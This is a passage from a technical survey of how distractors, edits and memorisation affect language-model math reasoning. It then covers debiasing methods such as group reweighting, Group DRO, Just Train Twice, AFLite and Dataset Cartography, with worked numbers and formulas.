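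An added clause also makes the problem longer and introduces another number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects with filler clauses of matched length. One kind of filler contains the same digits as the irrelevant clause but uses them only as description, as a sign by Oliver's gate with a 5 on it would. Another kind contains no digits.

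The filler with digits lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the models wrote out their reasoning and by 6.7 points when they answered directly. The irrelevant clauses lowered it about twice as much in the first case and 1.5 times as much in the second. The filler without digits had no measurable effect. Length therefore explains none of the drop from the irrelevant clauses, and an extra number explains between half and two-thirds of it. The rest comes from what the clause means, for instance when a model reads "smaller than average" as a reason to subtract.

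### Measured amounts of distraction

GSM-NoOp shows whether an irrelevant clause distracts a model. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, which controls the amount of irrelevant context to show how the harm grows with it. The GSM-DC generator first draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The arrows never form a loop, so the generator can compute the quantities one after another. It then picks a solution path that has a set number of steps and ends at the quantity in the question.

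A simple problem has two quantities on its path. Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, and Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets. The task is to find the number of Zion Markets. The generator can then add a third quantity as a distractor, such as a number of seafood shops that is 2 more than the number of Zion Markets. An arrow may lead from the path to a distractor but never back, so the answer is still 4.

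The generator adds as many distractors as the experimenter wants, writes each relation as a sentence from a template, and shuffles the sentences. For two-step problems, the light level has up to 2 distractors, the medium level 3 or 4, and the hard level 5 or more. The solution path stays fixed across levels, so any added difficulty comes from the distractors. But distractors also lengthen the text, and GSM-DC has no filler text of matching length to measure that effect separately.

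A program can check the model's written solution against the graph. This is an advantage of generated problems more widely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how iGSM, an earlier generator from which GSM-DC takes its sentence templates, keeps the full calculation behind each problem for the same purpose. Yang and colleagues report three scores:

- Path accuracy counts a solution as correct if it uses every quantity it needs and no others, whatever the arithmetic.
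- Step accuracy also requires every equation to be right.
- Answer accuracy checks only the final number.

A solution that writes 3 + 1 = 5 follows the right path but fails on step accuracy. One that includes the seafood shops in the sum fails on both path and step accuracy. Path accuracy minus step accuracy therefore gives the share of problems on which the model chose the right quantities but miscalculated.

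Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on problems without distractors and tested it on problems of up to 15 steps. Its step accuracy was 82.0% without distractors and 35.9% with them. When distractors were present, the model failed mostly by choosing the wrong quantities. It chose a wrong path on 58.7% of these problems (a path accuracy of 41.3%), and it chose the right path but made arithmetic errors on 5.4%.

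Larger models, given five worked examples and no further training, also did worse as distractors increased. On five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 cut Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy stayed higher, so many solutions that failed the strict check still ended in the right number. Some of those answers may be luck, because GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5 (so 4 × 4 gives 1), and a random guess among the five possible answers is right 20% of the time. This unusual arithmetic may also cause some of the step errors.

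Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta at five steps. If error means 100% minus step accuracy, this does not match the accuracies above, where error rises from 57% to 81% as distractors increase fifteenfold, which gives an exponent of about 0.13. Accuracy clearly falls as distractors are added, but the formula can't safely be used to predict accuracy with more distractors.

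### Edits that change the method

A model that matches each problem to a familiar method will still succeed when only the numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes small edits to problems so that the familiar method no longer works. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sat in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must have sat next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit together with the second presenter in the middle. When three people sit together, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three had to sit together but gave the original problem's answer of 1/12.

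Huang and colleagues edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, to make two versions of each. The simple version can still be solved with the original method, while the hard version requires a new one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions than on the originals.

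The hard versions are harder by design, so the gap alone does not show that models misapply old methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, though these shares are rough because the samples are so small. Stronger evidence is that adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt sometimes made a model do worse on the hard version. Difficulty cannot explain that drop, because the hard version is the same in both cases.

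The drop does not seem to depend on having memorised particular training problems. The model o1-mini lost 14.6 points on problems from MATH's training set and 17.4 on problems from its test set. Both sets are public, however, so a model may have seen either.

Another way to avoid the problem of difficulty is to make the altered version plainer than the original. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) alters known riddles so that the trick disappears and a literal answer is correct. The nine models still treated 49.7% of the altered riddles as trick questions, compared with 82.7% of the genuine ones. The more strongly a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered copy. General difficulty would not produce these opposite effects, so this is some of the best evidence that recall itself causes errors.

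Small edits of similar size can lower accuracy by different amounts. *VeRA* (2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition, by similar amounts (an average of 0.28 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1), but accuracy fell twice as much on the 2024 problems. The 2024 variants may have been harder, or the models may have known the older problems better, but the size of the edits does not show which.

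### Logic puzzles altered after training

In the tests described so far, researchers have to guess what a model saw in training. Xie and colleagues avoided this by doing the fine-tuning themselves, using knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann might say that Ben is a knave, while Ben says that they are both knights. The only solution is that Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. A model that has memorised the first puzzle would wrongly give the same answer to the second.

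Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini separately on puzzles with different numbers of people, mostly using 1,000 puzzles for each number. A program then altered the training puzzles by replacing all or part of a statement, changing the names, or reordering the statements, and recomputed every answer. Replacing all or part of a statement caused more inconsistency than changing the names or order. The memorisation score reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles.

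An altered puzzle can be harder than its original, and a model can be inconsistent without having memorised anything. Puzzles the model never saw in training control for both, since they are altered in the same way. The fine-tuned models were generally more inconsistent on their training puzzles than on unseen ones, and this difference is better evidence of memorisation than the score alone.

Some changes test a different shortcut. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as the ones who always lie, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models may have relied on the usual association of knights with honesty, which the fine-tuning puzzles also supported. Llama's resulting memorisation score of about 80% therefore does not measure how many individual puzzles it remembered.

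The models learned to solve new puzzles even while memorising. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen ones, up from almost none. During Llama's training, the memorisation score rose even as the model became more consistent on the puzzles it solved. Under the score's formula, if accuracy rises from 50% to 100% while consistency improves from 40% to 60%, the score still rises from 0.30 to 0.40. A rising score therefore does not show that reasoning is getting worse.

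### Tests that still separate strong models

By 2024, changing the names and numbers in grade-school problems no longer separated the best models. Adding irrelevant context has also become a much weaker test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and finds that performance collapses with added context in GPT-4o-mini, but not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

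Larger differences appear when the problems are harder and the text looks less familiar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to the text of AIME problems. The average drops in accuracy vary widely:

| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The benchmark's paper attributes the drops in the open models, Qwen3 and Nemotron, to overfitting to the standard format and order of problems. Claude's result is harder to explain this way, since Claude is a leading model with high accuracy on the original problems. A model may also fail because it cannot recover the original text, even if it could solve the problem from that text. Asking the model to restore the text first would help distinguish these failures.

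*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested, and that scores fell more on GSM8K than on the other tasks. A typo can remove the word that determines which operation to use, so this drop measures tolerance of damaged text more than reliance on a shortcut.

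Even a strong model can be highly accurate on the original problems and still show a large gap. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests reasoning about what programs do when they run. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on the original problems, but the robustness measure showed a change of −19.52 after the alterations. By contrast, the strong results on MATH-Perturb come from models that are now almost two years old, and current models may well do better on its hard versions.

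## Reweighting when the shortcut is labelled

When a practitioner knows the cue and can mark which training problems contain it, they can group the problems and change how much each group counts. The simplest method gives every group the same total weight. A more elaborate method, Group DRO, changes the weights during training according to how badly the model is doing on each group.

### Balancing the groups

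Take the same mix as in the earlier examples, 900 aligned problems and 100 conflicting ones. Subsampling drops 800 aligned problems at random. Oversampling repeats each conflicting problem nine times. Inverse-frequency weighting keeps every problem once and gives each problem in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $G$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the group. With two groups, this gives the same values as the importance weights calculated earlier, about 0.56 for an aligned problem and 5 for a conflicting one.

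| Method | Total weight, aligned | Total weight, conflicting | Conflicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Subsampling | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Oversampling | 900 | 100 × 9 = 900 | 50% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 900 × 0.56 = 500 | 100 × 5 = 500 | 50% |

Developers often apply such weights by drawing from the two groups equally often. After 1,000 draws, the model has trained on each conflicting problem about five times but on only about 384 different aligned problems. Weighted sampling therefore works partly like subsampling if training stops early.

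Balancing aligned against conflicting problems can still leave the cue correlated with the answer. In the earlier "Please note" example, suppose that 90 of the 100 conflicting problems contain the words and have the answer no, while the other 10 lack the words and have the answer yes. With weights of 0.56 for aligned problems and 5 for conflicting ones, the answer is no for 64% of the weighted problems that contain the words but 83% of those that don't. Giving all four combinations of answer and cue equal total weight removes the correlation, but each of the 10 problems in the smallest group then needs a weight of 25.

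### Group DRO

Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore minimise the loss of the worst group directly. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

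where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. If the test data may be any mixture of the groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so minimising that loss protects against every mixture.

Training only on the current worst group would make the process unstable, since the worst group can change from one step to the next. Group DRO instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and raises the weights of high-loss groups gradually. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update in a form equivalent to

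$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, and the two updates alternate.

Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5, the average loss is 0.2 on aligned problems and 1.2 on conflicting ones, and $\eta$ is 1. The aligned weight becomes 0.5 × $e^{0.2}$, or 0.611, and the conflicting weight becomes 0.5 × $e^{1.2}$, or 1.660. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.269 and 0.731. The aligned weight is spread over 900 problems and the conflicting weight over only 100, so each conflicting problem now counts about 24 times as much as an aligned one, compared with 9 times under simple balancing.

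A step size of 0.1 would have raised the conflicting group's weight only to 0.525, but ten such updates at the same losses would also bring it to 0.731. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal, and they shift back if the aligned group's loss becomes higher. A group whose loss stays high because its problems are harder or its labels are wrong will keep gaining weight, even if the shortcut is not the cause.

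Fixed weights cannot always match Group DRO. If the loss is convex (roughly, it has a single valley), some set of fixed weights leads to the Group DRO solution, but neural networks have no such guarantee. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example case where a compromise setting of the model keeps the worse of the two losses at 0.6. Any fixed weighting leads instead to one of two extreme settings, where the worse loss is 1.0.

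### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO in 2019 on three classification tasks:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The experimenters pasted 95% of the birds in each training class onto the matching background, water or land.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" go with contradiction.

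The first two tasks used an image network and the third used BERT. Worst-group accuracy on new examples depended heavily on how long training lasted:

| Task | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

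With full training, all models reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group, and Group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, though they differed by almost 17 points on Waterbirds.

The early-stopping columns overstate the benefit, because an image model trained normally for one pass has hardly learned the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ordinary training reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, while Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Inverse-frequency weighting came close to Group DRO on the two image tasks, with 88.0% and 83.3%, but scored below ordinary training on MultiNLI, with 64.8%.

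### Why weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the animal with the larger weight. After enough passes over the data, their predictions were indistinguishable, for most weight ratios, from those of networks trained without weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reports consistent results.

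The fading follows from the shape of the loss. For a problem with two possible answers, let the margin $m$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. A weight of 5 changes this to

$$5e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 5)} \approx e^{-(m - 1.6)}$$

so it has about the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.6. That is a large change when typical margins are around 2. A model that fits every example can keep lowering its loss by increasing all its margins, and once they reach 50, a difference of 1.6 hardly affects where the model draws the line between answers. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) studies how weights change the speed at which a linear model approaches its final solution.

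Zhai and colleagues proved that Group DRO's changing weights do not avoid the problem in linear models with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one total combination fits every label exactly. All weightings that reach a perfect fit therefore produce the same model. The proof also covers extremely wide networks under certain conditions, one of which is that every example keeps some weight. The result therefore does not apply to subsampling, which gives dropped examples zero weight.

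This does not explain why the shared solution relies on the shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that large models tend towards solutions that require them to memorise fewer examples. In the set of 900 aligned and 100 conflicting problems, a model that uses the cue must memorise the 100 conflicting ones. If the model relied on arithmetic instead and got 20% of problems wrong, it would have to memorise 200, so it would tend to use the cue. Reweighting leaves both counts unchanged, whereas subsampling to 100 problems of each kind reduces the count for arithmetic to 40 and leaves the count for the cue at 100.

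Their experiments on CelebA fit this account. With inverse-frequency weights, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the smallest network to below 40% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. With subsampling, a large network reached 84.9% using only 3.4% of the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help linear classifiers in a similar way when extreme feature values are fairly common.

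The argument depends on how well the model can do the intended task. If its arithmetic were wrong on only 2% of the 1,000 problems, it would need to memorise 20, and the intended method would require less memorisation than the cue even without subsampling. This may be true of a capable language model fine-tuned on easy problems, but it shouldn't be assumed for problems near the limit of the model's ability.

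### Regularisation and early stopping

Example weights matter again if regularization keeps the model from fitting the training set so closely. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, which discourages the large parameters needed for very large margins. Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small. In both cases, the model still makes errors or has high loss on some examples, and the weights affect which ones.

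Ordinary amounts of regularisation may be too small. Sagawa and colleagues had to raise the usual L2 penalty by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, no L2 penalty they tried helped BERT, but stopping training after three passes over the data did. Zhai and colleagues likewise conclude from theory that regularisation leaves the final model almost unchanged if it barely lowers the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. They also point out that the effect of a given weight depends on the strength of the penalty, so practitioners have to choose the two together.

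Even with regularisation, a model may fit a small group well in training but fail on new examples from that group. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.03 to the loss of a group of 900 and 0.1 to that of a group of 100. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

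Another option is to train the whole model normally and then retrain only its last layer on balanced data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this works for classifiers because the earlier layers have usually learned useful features for every group and a single layer has less capacity to memorise. A language model uses its last layer to predict each token of a solution, so it is less clear that retraining that layer would change how the model reasons.

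Fading may be a smaller problem in typical language-model fine-tuning, which makes only a few passes over the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effects of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. However, a conflicting problem with a weight of 5 appears about 15 times in three passes of weighted sampling, and a large model may memorise it. Tracking accuracy on unseen conflicting problems during training would show when memorisation starts.

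### Plain balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods on the same three tasks and on CivilComments, which asks whether an online comment is toxic. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and task, and ran each combination five times. The worst-group accuracies were:

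| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Group weights (by sampling) | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, it averages 81.3%, the same as group weights and slightly below subsampling's 82.2%. Ordinary training did far better than in the 2019 experiments, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tuned more settings. Group DRO's lead over ordinary training shrank from 28 points to under 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA.

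In MultiNLI, unlike the other tasks, only about 7% of training examples contain one of the negation words. Subsampling shrinks all six groups to the size of the smallest, 1,521 examples, and so discards more than 95% of the data to correct a cue that most examples do not contain. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss cancels much of the benefit and that Group DRO can correct a mild correlation more gently. A keyword in word problems could well be similar, since "altogether" would appear in only a small share of a large training set, so Group DRO may be worth its extra complexity there.

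Subsampling depended least on strong regularisation and early stopping. Without either, its average fell by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for group weights. It also took 5 minutes per pass, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

Group labels were most valuable in the validation set, the held-out data used to choose the settings and the stopping point. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Group DRO fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, well below the 73.5% that ordinary training reached with a labelled validation set. Someone who can label only a few hundred problems should therefore probably start with the validation set.

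### Group labels for reasoning problems

These classification tasks have only two or three possible answers, so they form few groups. Word problems can have any number as their answer, so grouping by the final answer would produce thousands of tiny groups. A more useful label is the method the problem requires, or whether the shortcut gives the right answer.

| Cue | Possible groups | Source of the labels |
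|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Operation needed, with or without the word | A text search finds the word, and the worked solution shows the operation |
| Template | Template and the method it requires | The program that generated the problems, or annotators for problems that people wrote |
| Solution length | Number of steps, with or without a feature that usually goes with it | A program that counts equations or tokens |

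Sagawa and colleagues used a simple text search to label negation in MultiNLI. For "altogether", a program could also apply the shortcut by adding all the numbers in the problem. It would mark the marble problem as aligned and the van problem as conflicting. Multi-step problems and irrelevant numbers would cause some errors, so a teacher or another annotator would need to check a sample.

Imperfect labels can still help. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related label, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four true groups, compared with 86.7% using the exact label and 37.8% for ordinary training. Having many groups is a bigger problem with small datasets. In a set of 1,000 problems, ten templates, four operations and three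 ranges of solution length make 120 groups, with an average of about eight problems each.

Solution length also distorts Group DRO's weights if the loss is a sum over tokens. A 200-token solution with an average loss of 0.1 per token has a total loss of 20, while a 50-token solution with an average of 0.3 has a total of 15. Group DRO would move weight to the long solutions, although the model predicts their tokens better. Averaging over tokens avoids this, but the loss still mostly reflects how well the model predicts the wording. A group can have a high loss because its solutions use unusual phrasing, even when the model gets the answers right.

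### Evidence from language models

More recent results for text still come mainly from classification. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT on MultiNLI and two other sentence-pair tasks. Group DRO raised average accuracy on shifted test sets from 50.7% to 63.2%, the best result among the methods they class as needing group information, but lowered accuracy on ordinary tests by 0.7 points. On separate stress tests, Group DRO gained only 1.6 points, perhaps because those tests depend less on the labelled cues. Their own method, which infers the groups from a small model's errors, reached 67.1% on the shifted tests without group labels.

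Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply group weights when fine-tuning language models on reasoning problems. Cao and colleagues include Group DRO as a baseline for SART, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, where the groups can be levels of difficulty instead of combinations of answer and cue. Shuieh and colleagues planted cues in mathematics data, so group labels would have been easy to produce, but they compared only training methods without group weights. Research on group weights themselves still mostly uses the older tasks. For example, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

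Some work on reasoning changes the problems instead of reweighting them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) separates the events that a problem describes from its logical structure, so that a model cannot rely on familiar associations between events. The paper reports that models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, outperformed both larger models and models given standard fine-tuning. It does not report how group weights would perform on the same problems.

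## Finding suspect examples without labels

To set group weights, a practitioner must know which cue the shortcut relies on. Without that knowledge, they can still guess which examples conflict with a shortcut from how a model learns. Such methods usually assume that the model learns the shortcut early in training, so examples that fit it soon become easy while conflicting ones stay hard.

### When the shortcut comes first

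*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on images of handwritten digits. Each digit was assigned a colour, and 99% of the training images used the assigned colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the network had to name the colour instead, the correlation barely affected accuracy (99.97% with it, 100% without). Colour is easier to recognise than a digit, so the network learned colour in both cases.

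The losses followed the same pattern. When colour was the cue, the loss on aligned images quickly fell close to zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. When the digit was the cue, the two losses were nearly the same. An early model's errors therefore point to conflicting examples only if the cue is easier to learn than the task. A cue may be easier to learn than addition for a small model that is still learning to add, but probably not for a large model that already adds fluently.

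### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn the assumption into a simple procedure, known as JTT:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the error set $E$, the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each example in the error set $\lambda$ times.

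The second model therefore minimises the weighted loss from earlier, with a weight of $\lambda$ for each example in $E$ and 1 for every other. If the first model trains for too long, it memorises the conflicting examples and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well, and shorter and longer runs did worse.

Liu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
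|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Without using group labels for the training data, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Most of the examples in its error set were not from the worst group. That group made up about 1% of the training data on each task, and its share of the error set was 19.1% on Waterbirds but only 2.2% on MultiNLI, where JTT closed less than half of the gap.

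JTT still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small labelled set was enough on Waterbirds, where JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

### Wrong labels in the error set

A model's answer also counts as an error when it is right but the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong in each part of the "Please note" set, which has 900 aligned and 100 conflicting problems. The first model follows the cue every time, and JTT then repeats each of its errors 10 times.

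| Problems | Number | In the error set? | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, right label | 855 | No | 855 |
| Aligned, wrong label | 45 | Yes | 450 |
| Conflicting, right label | 95 | Yes | 950 |
| Conflicting, wrong label | 5 | No | 5 |

Of the 140 problems in the error set, 45 (32%) have wrong labels. Wrong labels were 5% of the data but now carry 20% of the total weight. If JTT repeated the errors 20 times, the wrong labels on aligned problems would have a total weight of 900, more than the 855 for the right labels on those problems. The rule that best fits the data would then be to answer the opposite of what the cue suggests. Its answers would match labels with a combined weight of 2,800 out of 3,660, compared with 2,755 for correct addition.

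Label noise does more damage when fewer problems conflict with the cue. If only 20 of the 1,000 problems did, the error set would contain 68 problems, and 72% of them would have wrong labels.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) reports the same effect in related two-stage methods, whose error sets fill up with mislabelled majority examples. Training the first model with a noise-resistant loss does not solve the problem. The model then predicts the right answer for a mislabelled example, but that answer disagrees with the label, so the example still enters the error set.

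Korakakis and colleagues added 5% label noise to MultiNLI and tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. JTT scored 33.4%, compared with 38.1% for ordinary training. But the noise also cut ordinary training's accuracy on the standard test from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so few wrong labels. Something else may have gone wrong in these runs, so they only weakly support the argument.

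### A biased model beside the main one

Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time and updates the weights continually. One network is deliberately biased towards easy examples. Its loss, for an example whose correct label has probability $p$, is

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already predicts well, which strengthens any shortcut it has started to learn.

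The main network weights each example by

$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^B}{\ell_i^B + \ell_i^D}$$

where $\ell_i^B$ is the biased network's loss and $\ell_i^D$ is the main network's. A conflicting example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. An aligned example with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2. Wrong labels are a problem here too. If the main network starts to memorise a mislabelled example and its loss drops to 0.3, while the biased network's loss stays at 3, the weight rises to 0.91.

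With 99.5% of the digit images aligned, the method raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used colour labels, reached 59.7%. But in Liu and colleagues' comparison, the method's worst-group accuracy was below JTT's on all four tasks. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 58.8%, barely above that of ordinary training.

### Dropping predictable examples

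AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) drops easy examples instead of giving more weight to hard ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to filter a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and use it to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
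2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and repeat with the rest, until few examples score above a set threshold.

The classifiers never predict an example they have trained on, so memorisation cannot hide a conflicting example as it can in JTT.

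Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Training on the filtered data instead of the full set raised accuracy on one part of HANS from 28.2% to 46.3%, while a random subset of the same size gave 19.6%. But accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on questions about who did what to whom. In a test on unusual photographs, an image model scored 20.6% when trained on all its data, 10.4% when trained on the 40% that filtering kept, and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%.

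Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sort examples by how a model's predictions change during training. If $p_{i,e}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$ after pass $e$, then over $K$ passes its confidence and variability are

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} p_{i,e}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}(p_{i,e}-\mu_i)^2}$$

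| Probability after each of five passes | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Easy to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Hard to learn |

Training on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande gave 87.6% accuracy on an older set of similar problems, compared with 86.0% for all the data and 83.9% for the third with the highest confidence. Accuracy on WinoGrande itself fell by one point. The gain under shift is modest, and finding the ambiguous examples requires a full training run.

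The map also helps find wrong labels, because many mislabelled examples are among the hard-to-learn ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector to flag likely errors by their low confidence. When they relabelled a sample from SNLI by hand, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the others. Someone using JTT could check the low-confidence part of the error set this way before upweighting it.

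### Mixing representations

Korakakis and colleagues' method, InterpoLL, keeps all the examples and their weights but alters the list of numbers that the network computes from each input, its representation. As in JTT, a model's errors identify the minority examples, and all the others count as majority examples. For each majority example $x_i$ in a training batch, InterpoLL picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and combines their representations:

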